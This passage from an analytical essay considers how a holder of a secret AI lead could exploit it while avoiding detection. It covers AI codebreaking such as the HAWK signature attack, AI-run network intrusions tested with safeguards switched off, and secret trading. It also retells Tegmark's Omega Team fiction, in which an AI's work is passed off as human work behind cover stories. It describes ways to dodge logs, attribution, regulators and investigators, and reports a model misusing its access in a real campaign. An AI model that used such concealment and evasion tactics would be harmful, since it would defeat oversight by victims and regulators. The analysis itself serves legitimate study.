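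Intelligence services record other people's traffic whether or not they can read it, so the recording alone is not suspicious. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". The only physical trace of the codebreaking itself is the computing it takes, which the holder of a secret lead could hide among the other work of a known data centre.

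This is the closest modern parallel to Ultra. The enemy can learn of the break only from someone who knows about it or from what the holder does with the messages, so the holder needs the same precautions the Allies took, such as a second plausible source for each fact it acts on.

Recorded messages also keep some of their value after the enemy discovers the break and changes its cipher, because it cannot take them back. If a year's messages lose 30% of their value each year, an archive of the last ten years is worth about 3.2 times as much as one year of new messages.

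Forgery is riskier. A digital signature proves who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. Breaking signatures doesn't help anyone read old recordings, but it lets them pose as somebody else. The victim then has a copy of the forgery, and the person whose signature it carries knows they didn't make it.

### What Claude found in HAWK

The best public example of AI codebreaking is an attack on HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break older public-key systems. Its designers came from several countries and included Leo Ducas (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). HAWK had reached the third round of a competition held by NIST, the American standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review. Then one Anthropic researcher, working with Claude Mythos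 Preview, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), mathematicians already knew that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry, but they did not know whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. One of Claude's agents dismissed the idea as infeasible. A second agent found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

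The discovery cut the number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. At a billion steps a second, a computer would have needed about 585 years before the discovery and less than five minutes after it. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as strong as its designers had intended. They withdrew it the day after Anthropic published. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack endangered no real messages.

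Such an attack may be hard to keep secret. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and the price was low enough that any rival with a comparable model could have paid for the same search.

Claude's other main result shows that a result can be harder to check than to find. Claude made an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack covers only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and requires an infeasible number of messages chosen by the attacker. Claude found the speedup in a week, but two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green on Cryptography Engineering, calls the two results very different in quality.

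The holder of a secret lead could not ask outside cryptographers to check its work, so it would do best with attacks whose output shows that they worked. The HAWK attack recovers a key, for example, and a break of recorded traffic would produce readable text.

### A secret that lasted from summer to December

While the public discussed HAWK, several developers kept a more serious development secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the US government that they were making much faster progress than they had expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

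The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, because the labs are responsible for their own security.

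The secret then came out over a few days, though nobody had visibly used it. There were rumours online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. Apple, Microsoft, Google and five other companies urged everyone to do the same. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older systems. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery.

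On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They announced no pause and did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, so outsiders learned that a lead existed but very little about its size.

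The companies are moving their own systems to the new ciphers by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. A state that wanted to exploit such a weakness would find it awkward to do the same. A sudden switch would hint that it knew of the weakness, but if it kept the vulnerable cipher, a rival who found the same weakness could read its messages.

IBM's cryptographers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they discovered a powerful new method of attack while designing DES, an earlier American standard cipher. They strengthened DES against it and kept the method secret at the NSA's request. It stayed secret for about sixteen years, even though the published design of DES contained a clue to it. Academics published the method around 1990 and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well, and IBM's Don Coppersmith explained why in 1994.

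In 2026 a holder would have had a better excuse to change ciphers, because fear of quantum computers was already an accepted reason to do so. American national security systems already had a deadline of 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), so a government that moved early would have looked prudent.

### Whether to stop looking

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports careful disclosure, including time to prepare defences before details come out. But she argues that people trust ciphers because experts have tried hard to break them, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few labs. The article discloses that she co-founded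 a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement.

The argument for a pause is that even an unfinished attack is worth stealing, and spies cannot steal work that the labs have not done.

Which side is right depends mostly on how quickly an adversary would find the same weaknesses unaided. Theft is the bigger danger if that would take five years, but if it would take five months, a pause mainly deprives defenders of a warning. The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest the shorter time, though both companies have better models than most of their rivals. The general idea was public by September, when Pimpale (2026) argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption.

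In a July passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green was fairly optimistic about a new public ability to attack ciphers. Green thought there could hardly be a better time for it, because the world was already replacing its old public-key systems. That benefit depends on the ability being public, since a state that alone had it could let others adopt a flawed new cipher and say nothing.

### Inside someone else's network

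Encryption protects messages in transit, but they must be readable at each end. If the holder of the lead cannot crack the cipher, it can break into the recipient's computers instead. There it must log in, run programs and send files out, and each of these actions may leave a record on a machine the victim controls.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how well current models can do this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

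Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a test network in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute running the test had not seen in its earlier test networks.

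AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than it had intended. More importantly for secrecy, nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it. AISI had noted the same limitation in its earlier tests, which also did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. The results show that AI can get through a hardened network without human help, but they provide very little evidence about whether it would go unnoticed.

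### How long intruders go unnoticed

Past break-ins give some idea of how long intruders have before they are noticed. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. The median was 26 days when an outsider such as the police raised the alarm, and five when the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom.

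Spies stay in networks much longer than criminals because they don't need to reveal themselves. In September 2025 Google reported that one group of intruders, which it suspected of links to China, had remained undetected for 393 days on average. American agencies said in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. These figures are probably too low because they leave out break-ins that nobody has found.

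A fast AI might finish before the victim has much chance to notice. If the chance of discovery were the same every hour, a median of 11 days to discovery would imply only about a 4% risk in the 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed. After 17 such break-ins, though, the chance that at least one victim had noticed would be about 50%. The real risk is probably higher, because a model racing through a network would likely set off more alarms per hour than a patient human.

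An intruder that leaves early still risks detection, because the victim keeps its logs. Anthropic found out months later, from its own records, that its models had entered outside systems. If the holder only decrypts a recording, the victim has nothing to examine later.

One discovery can also expose many break-ins if the attackers used the same way in each time. In 2020 the security company FireEye noticed that somebody had registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account. The investigation led to a tampered update to SolarWinds' widely used network management software, and from there to intrusions at about a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies. The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, had been careful for more than a year.

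### Working out who did it

Investigators usually identify an intruder by comparing the break-in with earlier ones. They look at the tools, the servers that controlled them, the intruder's working hours, the choice of victims and any mistakes. Governments can also use what their own spies have learned.

The method assumes that each group has stable habits, and AI weakens that assumption. Researchers have already had AI agents imitate five known hacking groups, including Russia's APT28 and North Korea's Lazarus Group. A holder could also copy a rival's habits, or write new tools for each target so that no two break-ins matched. Either tactic would help the holder avoid retaliation but wouldn't protect its access, because a victim can shut out an intruder without identifying it.

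An AI that carries out cyberattacks may behave in recognisable ways. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations. At the campaign's peak the model made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human team could match. It also sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work. Anthropic discovered the campaign because the attackers were using its service, but the holder of a secret model would run it on its own machines, where no supplier would notice. The victim's logs could still show the inhuman speed, so a careful holder would have to slow the model down and lose part of its advantage.

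### Losing the lead without being caught

A holder can keep its lead secret and still lose its advantage, because many break-ins depend on zero-days that other people may find and fix.

When Axelrod and Iliev published their formula in 2014, the benchmark was that others would rediscover only 3–5% of zero-days within three years. At that rate, less than 2% a year, a holder could save one for a crisis with little fear of losing it. In 2017, Ablon and Bogart's RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, which drew on rare access to a private collection of zero-days, put the rate at about 6% a year.

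Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for 2026, but the indirect evidence suggests it is much higher. Anthropic says Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software it tried, including several major encryption libraries. Other developers' models now search the same programs. The security company Irregular tests how well models find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category.

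A company that had kept a model as good as GPT-6 Astra to itself would have been able to find security flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol could not. Once OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, many other people could have started finding them too. AISI estimated in 2025 that models anyone can download trailed the best models in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months. It has since found a narrower gap, but cautions that downloadable models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

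Faster rediscovery should make a holder willing to act for lower stakes. In the earlier example, the stakes were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, and one use was 90% likely to give the secret away. If each period is a year and persistence is 98%, about what the 2014 benchmark implies, the holder should wait for stakes of 32. If rivals have an even chance of finding the flaw each year, the best threshold falls to 8, so the holder should act on half of all occasions instead of one in six. Faster rediscovery alone lowers the secret's total value from about 21 to about 13.

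These averages don't distinguish between flaws that rival models would soon find and flaws they would miss for years. A model far ahead of the rest would find both kinds. It would make sense for the holder to use the easy ones at once and save the hard ones, if it could tell them apart. That would require a good estimate of its rivals' abilities, which is difficult to make if they also keep their best models private.

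Defenders benefit from the same searches. In August 2026, AI and technology companies signed an open letter that described AI as a new way to "fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years", as reported in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). However, Anthropic notes that AI finds bugs so quickly that people struggle to check and repair them, so a flaw may stay open for some time after its discovery.

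That delay could suit a holder who cares more about secrecy than exclusive access. An investigator who finds a zero-day in a victim's network has evidence of an unusually capable attacker, whereas almost anyone could have used a publicly known flaw that the victim had not fixed. A holder can therefore do some of its spying with ordinary methods and save its best discoveries for targets that have no other weakness.

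A lead in codebreaking lasts longer than a lead in finding software flaws, because a company can repair its own program but the whole world has to replace a broken cipher. But RSA and elliptic curves were already being replaced before anyone announced an AI attack, and the warnings of December 2026 will speed this up. A state that had secretly broken these systems would gradually lose access to new messages, even if no one suspected it.

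The holder might not know why its access had disappeared. The target could have found the intrusion or just installed a routine update. Britain faced the same problem when the German navy added a fourth rotor to Enigma. Suppose a holder thinks there is a 5% chance that a target has detected it during the year. If the target has, there is a 90% chance that it will close off the access. If it hasn't, there is still a 30% chance that routine changes will do so. Losing access would then raise the chance that the target knows to only about 14%. The holder could probably continue safely against other targets, but if it used the same tools on them and guessed wrong, it could lose access to them all.

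## Trading in financial markets

A holder that can forecast events or read other people's messages still has to turn that knowledge into something it wants. Trading turns it directly into money, because anyone who knows that a share is worth more than its current price can buy it and sell it later at a profit. But a trader, unlike a codebreaker, has to deal with outsiders to gain anything.

### Mollick's argument

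In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argued in a social media post that the owner of a superhuman AI would first use it to trade in financial markets, since this would "almost by definition" be the easiest way to make money from it fast. He wrote that the first lab to build one would therefore "almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could", because trading would pay better than charging customers for access. *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), an AI-generated article on gentic.news, quotes the post.

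An AI that was better at research than every other trader would earn something from trading, but it is unclear how much. If prices already reflected everything anyone could know, nobody would earn anything from research, so nobody would do it. Prices must therefore leave some reward for research. Economists call this the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox, and a 2026 report from the CFA Institute applies it to AI. The paradox does not show how large the reward is, and much of what moves prices cannot be known in advance by any trader.

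The CFA Institute report adds that when analysis is easy to run, it turns up many patterns that look real but aren't. When several AI systems trade on the same false pattern, their orders can make the pattern real for a while. Texas McCombs' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* warns that dozens of funds using the same two or three models could end up in the same positions. A holder with a better model might profit by predicting what those funds will do.

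### From a forecast to a profit

A trader can profit from a forecast only when it differs from the market price. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. A trader who puts the chance at 60% has no reason to buy, while one who correctly puts it at 70% gains 10 cents a contract on average, before fees. Public AI has caught up with the best human forecasters but has not reliably beaten market prices, so its forecasts alone would have earned little.

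Traders also have to choose which bets to make, how much to stake and when to get out. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replayed trades on prediction markets using the same forecasts each time and found, in a modest sample, that explicit rules for these choices noticeably improved the results.

A trader can make large profits from a small edge by using it often. Monchau quotes Robert Mercer, a former head of the hedge fund company Renaissance Technologies, who said the firm was right 50.75% of the time and "you can make billions that way". By the win-counting test used earlier, it would take about 40,000 independent bets to distinguish such a trader's record from luck. If the trader made 4,000 bets a day, an observer who could see every bet would have enough data in ten days.

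### How a large order spoils its own price

To buy a million shares, a trader has to find people willing to sell them. The cheapest sellers go first, and other traders notice the demand and raise their prices. Market impact is the price movement that a trader's own buying or selling causes, and it follows a simple rule known as the square-root law:

I = Yσ√(Q/V)

where:

- I is the average price movement by the time the order is complete, as a percentage of the price;
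- Y is a constant, usually a little below 1;
- σ is the daily volatility, or how much the price typically moves in a day;
- Q is the size of the whole order, including all the pieces the trader splits it into;
- V is the total amount traded in a day.

With Y = 1, a daily volatility of 2% and an order equal to a tenth of daily volume, the price moves by 2% × √0.1, or about 0.6%.

The square-root law is unusually well tested for finance. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Across more than 2,000 sets of stock data, the exponent averaged 0.489, very close to the 0.5 of a square root, and Y averaged 0.84. Economists disagree about the cause. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) finds a fault in each of the early explanations.

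The square-root law of market impact limits how much a trader can earn from a perfect forecast. Suppose an AI knows that a share will rise by 1% tomorrow. Trading in the share totals $1 billion a day, its daily volatility σ is 2%, and Y is 1. Buying pushes the price up by I in total, so the trader pays on average about two-thirds of I above the starting price. Selling afterwards costs the same again. The profit on a purchase of Q dollars is therefore about Q × (1% − 4/3 × I).

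| Order | Price movement, I | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.20% | $73,000 |
| $62.5 million | 0.50% | $208,000 |
| $100 million | 0.63% | $157,000 |
| $141 million | 0.75% | about 0 |
| $200 million | 0.89% | −$385,000 |

The best order is the one that moves the price by half the expected rise. If m is the expected rise, the most a trader can earn is

Vm³ ÷ (12Y²σ²)

Doubling an order from its most profitable size cuts the profit by about two-thirds, while doubling the edge m multiplies the maximum profit by eight. A holder of a hidden lead would therefore do better looking for larger mispricings than putting more money into small ones.

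If the AI found a hundred such shares every trading day, it would earn about $5.2 billion a year and would have to buy and sell $12.5 billion of shares a day. A forecast can earn more in a larger market. For a currency that trades $1 trillion a day and typically moves 0.5%, a forecast that is equally good relative to the usual movement would be worth about $52 million, if the same law holds there. One such forecast every trading day would earn $13 billion a year. But these forecasts may be much harder to find, because so many people study the main currencies.

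### Medallion

Jim Simons, a mathematician and former Cold War codebreaker, founded Renaissance Technologies, whose Medallion fund has kept an edge secret for longer than any other well-known fund. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Unsolved Mystery of the Medallion Fund’s Success* reported that the fund had averaged close to 70% a year before fees since 1988, without a losing year. Its fees rose to 5% of assets and 44% of profits, according to Fortune's 2024 obituary of Simons. Monchau puts the return from 1988 to 2022 at 39.9% a year.

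No investor could have compounded at that rate for the whole period, because $10 million would have grown to more than $1 trillion. *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (Rekenthaler, 2020) makes the same point with a fund that doubles every year, which would turn each dollar into more than a million in twenty years. Simons believed Medallion's methods would stop working if the fund grew too large. It stopped taking new money in 1993, removed outside investors in 2005, and paid out its profits every year to stay at around $10 billion (Monchau says the cap was $15 billion).

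Even so, Medallion had made about $55 billion over 28 years by about 2016, according to BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box*. That is an average of about $2 billion a year. A 70% annual return on $10 billion would be $7 billion.

Renaissance kept Medallion's method secret, although the fund's success was publicly known. The firm employed only about 300 people, who signed non-disclosure agreements when they joined and, after a couple of years, promised not to work for competitors, according to BloombergQuint's *Jim Simons Reveals Clues to Medallion Fund's Unrivaled Run*. They also received a share of the profits, so anyone who gave the method away would have reduced their own pay. Removing outside investors left fewer people entitled to ask questions.

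Renaissance also ran ordinary funds for the public. In 2020 Medallion gained 76% while the public funds had double-digit losses, so anyone could see that the company was keeping its best methods for itself. An AI developer could similarly trade with its best model and sell a weaker one, but customers would have no published returns to compare.

Medallion's fame would also help hide a fund that secretly used superhuman AI. Outsiders have known for decades that a small group of mathematicians at Renaissance could earn returns nobody else could explain, so they would probably compare a second such fund to Renaissance before they suspected superhuman AI.

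### Trials of language models as traders

Several groups have let language models trade with real or simulated money. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes two rounds of Alpha Arena, a contest run by the American research company Nof1. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on models that bet on events at two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports a trial mostly in currencies. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers thousands of agents that customers had set up.

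| Trial | Length | Starting money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency, 6 models | 17 days, Oct–Nov 2025 | $10,000 each | Two gained 22% and 5%, four lost 31–63% |
| Alpha Arena, US technology shares, 8 models in 4 contests | about 2 weeks from 20 Nov 2025 | $10,000 per entry | 6 of 32 entries gained, and a third of the money was lost overall |
| Prediction Arena on Kalshi, 6 models | 57 days, Jan–Mar 2026 | $10,000 each | All lost 16–31% |
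| DX Terminal Pro, cryptocurrency, 3,505 accounts | 21 days, Feb–Mar 2026 | Customers' own | The median account lost half, and 16% gained |
| HKU, mainly currencies, 10 models | 6 weeks from April 2026 | $100,000 each | From +9.9% to −15.1% |

These results depended heavily on the setting. The six Prediction Arena models lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, where they could choose their own markets. The DX Terminal Pro accounts paid a fee of 2.3% on every trade, which would ruin most people who trade often. Alibaba's Qwen made 43 trades in winning the first Alpha Arena and 1,418 in a single contest of the next round.

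Barton and colleagues also followed a second group of agents from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their trades, against 50% for comparable human traders. They often chose good positions but sold them badly. About 43% of positions were up by at least 3% at some point in the first day, but half of those ended in a loss. The researchers also replayed 416 recorded situations to several leading models and could not detect a difference in the quality of their decisions. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that strong financial knowledge did not mean profitable trading.

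A few trials were more encouraging. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that agents could make money in live markets, although one system's result on Tesla shares ranged from −39% to +22% depending on which model it used. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an account that gained 34.5% in simulated trading from March to August 2026, against 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. But the account had larger falls than the fund along the way, and it ran on fixed fallback rules, so the gain may not be due to the language models.

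*AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a Tsinghua University test on Chinese shares from the start of 2024 to April 2026. One model gained 85% and another lost 24%, while the market index gained 37%. The test replayed past prices, so a model may have learned during training what happened next. The researchers tried to keep the models from using such knowledge by removing anything that identified the companies.

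Most of these trials are far too short to separate skill from luck. If ten models with no skill traded for six weeks, in accounts with an annual volatility of 20%, the best would typically gain about 10%, as the winner of the HKU trial did. A fund that beats the market by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, needs about nine years to finish three standard deviations ahead.

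The trials also tested general models that anyone could use, most of which their developers have since replaced. The blog Flat Circle counted eleven such contests, according to a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026). At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two. Jim Moran, who writes the blog, thinks the same agents would do better inside a top hedge fund, with its data and faster trading. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, had not seen any AI trading bot with a lasting edge, but expected that when such strategies did work, "you will not hear about it for a while". If he is right, the lack of a public success is weak evidence against a secret one.

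### What brokers, exchanges and tax offices see

A trader's broker knows which client placed each order, and the banks that lend to a fund see many of its positions. On an exchange, the other side of a trade usually doesn't know who the trader is, but it can measure how prices move afterward. Market makers, firms that constantly quote prices to buy and sell, lose money to anyone who knows more than they do. If prices keep moving against them after they trade, they widen the gap between their two prices. In private deals they know the client and can refuse to trade, as bookmakers did with researchers who won too often.

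Splitting a large order into small pieces doesn't hide it completely. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) searched the anonymous record of trades in Apple shares for stretches in which buyers or sellers dominated. This reconstructed 1,012 likely large orders in twenty days, and the price moved in the expected direction in 86% of them. The method can mix several traders' orders together and doesn't identify the traders, but exchanges and regulators have names or account numbers. In the United States, a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail records every order in listed shares and options.

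Regulators use trading records mainly to look for insider trading and price manipulation, and an AI that draws better conclusions from public information is doing neither. An investigator who searched for a leak would find none. But the holder could not truthfully explain its profits without revealing that it has a better model than anyone else, so it would probably describe its methods as ordinary quantitative research.

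Trading ahead of takeovers would be risky for the holder of the lead, because regulators routinely check who bought shares in a company shortly before a bid for it. Suppose a large fund would by chance own shares in the target in 20 of the year's 100 takeovers. If it owned shares in 32 of the targets, it would already be three standard deviations above that. A holder whose AI could predict most takeovers would therefore do better to ignore nearly all of them and make its money from price movements that nobody investigates.

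Public filings reveal less. Managers with more than $100 million in American shares must publish a list of their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter, but a fund that holds shares for only a day will have little to list. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company must also disclose the stake, but a careful trader can stay below that threshold.

Tax authorities see profits, and disputes with them can make private arrangements public. In 2014 a US Senate inquiry into tax avoidance published details of how banks held Medallion's positions and lent it money, but it did not explain how the fund made its predictions. Renaissance's executives and investors agreed in 2021 to pay as much as $7 billion to settle the tax dispute.

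Court cases can also expose trading strategies. In 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued two former employees and their new employer, accusing them of taking a secret strategy. The proceedings revealed that the strategy traded Indian options and had earned about $1 billion in 2023. Brokers, exchanges and tax offices already had records of the trades, but India's market regulator investigated after noticing press reports about the case. In July 2025 it temporarily barred Jane Street from the market, accusing it of manipulation, which the firm denied.

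Someone who sees only a fund's annual results has to allow for luck. If 5,000 funds each had a 50% chance of beating the market in any year, about five would beat it ten years in a row.

### Bets that gave their owners away

Prediction markets are much smaller, and traders there have been caught after making far smaller profits. American prosecutors charged a soldier with turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). Investigators accused a Google employee of using company data to bet on Polymarket (Hively, 2026, *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*). A KPMG employee reportedly faces charges over bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit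 Clients*).

Small bets can attract attention too. In October 2026 Kalshi examined a few that correctly named an unlikely candidate as the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026). Exchanges have their own reasons to look for such bets, and ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes their race to curb insider trading.

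In these cases an investigator could start from the event, list the few people who might have known about it beforehand, and look for them among the winners. Someone who had traded shares profitably would be much harder to find, because thousands of people have innocent reasons to buy a share on any given day. The public cases also include only people who were caught, so they don't show what fraction of informed bettors go undetected.

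An AI that worked out the date of a military operation from public clues would place the same bets on a prediction market as a soldier who had seen the orders. Investigators would find no link between the holder and the army, but they would ask how it knew the date. A sensible holder would avoid betting on its best forecasts of single dramatic events in prediction markets, where the profits are small anyway.

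### Trading in secret or selling openly

OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to have well over a million AI chips running by the end of that year. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour each, a million chips would cost about $17.5 billion a year. A fund that earned $7 billion a year, as Medallion usually does, could rent about 400,000 of them. Secret trading on that scale could pay for a serious AI project but not for a leading developer's whole supply of chips.

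Selling access brings in far more than trading. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Much of that pays for the chips that serve customers, whereas a trading profit is nearly all gain. But if 40% of the revenue is left after those costs, that is still $40 billion, more than twice the roughly $18 billion the imaginary AI earned from shares and currencies together.

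Trading could catch up if the edge were much larger. Because profit grows with the cube of the edge, an AI that foresaw daily rises of 3% instead of 1% would earn 27 times as much from shares, about $140 billion a year. But each order would have to equal more than half of a normal day's trading in that share. Other investors would also be about $140 billion a year worse off, because every dollar a trader earns beyond the market's return comes from somebody else. They would look hard for the reason, and many would stop trading against the holder.

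The money would also come more slowly than Mollick suggests. A fund that starts with $1 billion and earns 70% a year needs more than four years to reach $10 billion. A developer with outside backers could start with more, but would have to tell them what the money was for.

The best argument for Mollick's view is that a trading edge, unlike help with programming, loses its value when others have it. If a developer sold a market-beating model to every hedge fund, the funds would compete until the profits were gone, so secrecy makes sense for trading. But a developer can sell one model and trade with a better one, giving up only the extra income the better model would have earned from customers.

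*When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a July 2026 essay in Big Technology, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about when to withhold a model. It argues that a developer with a long lead should sell its model at a high markup, while one with a narrow lead might do better to keep it and build products that competitors can't match. The essay doesn't consider trading, and it says that withholding the best models would probably wreck the income from selling access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea that week, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands".

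DeepSeek seems well placed to do what Mollick describes. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades with AI, so it had brokers, data and traders from the start. It has published its main models for anyone to download, but High-Flyer could still be trading with a better model, and outsiders would have trouble telling.

Mollick's prediction fits a hedge fund with its own exceptional model better than it fits OpenAI or Anthropic. The fund has no AI customers to lose, and outsiders would expect it to make money without explaining how. A publicly traded AI company would have to explain billions of dollars in trading income to its shareholders.

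## Products and discoveries presented as human work

Besides trading, the holder of a secret lead can earn money by selling what its AI makes, such as films, software or medicines, and saying that people made them. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opened his 2017 book *Life 3.0* with the fullest story of this kind, which also appeared in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*. The story is fiction and nearly every plan in it works, but each step has its own cover story, so a reader can test each one separately.

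### The Omega Team

The Omega Team is a small group inside a technology company. Their colleagues think they are dreamers who are decades from their goal. One Friday morning, while their families believe they are at a corporate retreat, they start up Prometheus, an AI that is good at designing other AI systems. By nightfall it has improved itself enough to earn money.

The Omegas start with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks such as transcribing recordings. They have already opened thousands of accounts there in the names of invented people. Prometheus writes a program for each kind of task it can do, and the Omegas earn more than $2 for every dollar they spend on rented computers. Their money doubles every eight hours until they limit their earnings to about $1 million a day to avoid attention.

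The Omegas then decide against trading, because they expect to earn more from products. They also reject computer games. A game runs on the customer's own machine, where Prometheus's code might escape or a curious customer might take it apart.

The Omegas settle on a media company that sells animated series for 49 cents an episode, using animation to avoid questions about who the actors are. The company says it buys most of its series from small studios in places that journalists rarely visit, such as Yakutsk in Siberia. Its few staff work on marketing, and tell anyone who asks that the production team is somewhere else and not giving interviews. Three months after the launch, the company is taking in more than $100 million a day. When people speculate that it has a powerful AI, the Omegas hire spokespeople to repeat the cover story. They also hire real screenwriters, who know nothing about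 the AI, Prometheus.

In the last step, Prometheus writes research reports on new technology, and the Omegas give them to engineers at several sites, telling each group that researchers at the other sites wrote them. New firms around the world then launch a much better battery, a cheap solar panel twice as efficient as its best competitor, a wire that superconducts at room temperature and several drugs. Lawyers hide the fact that the Omegas control all these firms.

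### Which steps would work today

Nobody in 2026 would be surprised that an AI can transcribe a recording. In 2023, researchers at EPFL in Switzerland estimated that between a third and nearly half of the workers on one Mechanical Turk task were already using language models. The weak point would be the false names. If each invented worker earned $100 a day, the Omegas would need 10,000 of them to make $1 million a day, and each would need a believable identity, a tax record and somewhere to receive the money. A bank's fraud department would probably find them before anyone looking for a secret AI did. The business would also earn less than in the story, because anyone can now use a public model for the same tasks.

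Audiences often consume AI work without knowing it (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025). *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that readers preferred such output to the work of expert human writers. A media company could therefore hide where its scripts came from, but it would struggle to explain its size. At 49 cents an episode, earning $100 million a day would mean selling about 200 million episodes daily. That is $36.5 billion a year, not far below Netflix's 2025 revenue of roughly $45 billion. Competitors and tax inspectors would want to know who made the animation. Animated films usually credit hundreds of people, and the studios in Yakutsk would have no animators on their payrolls.

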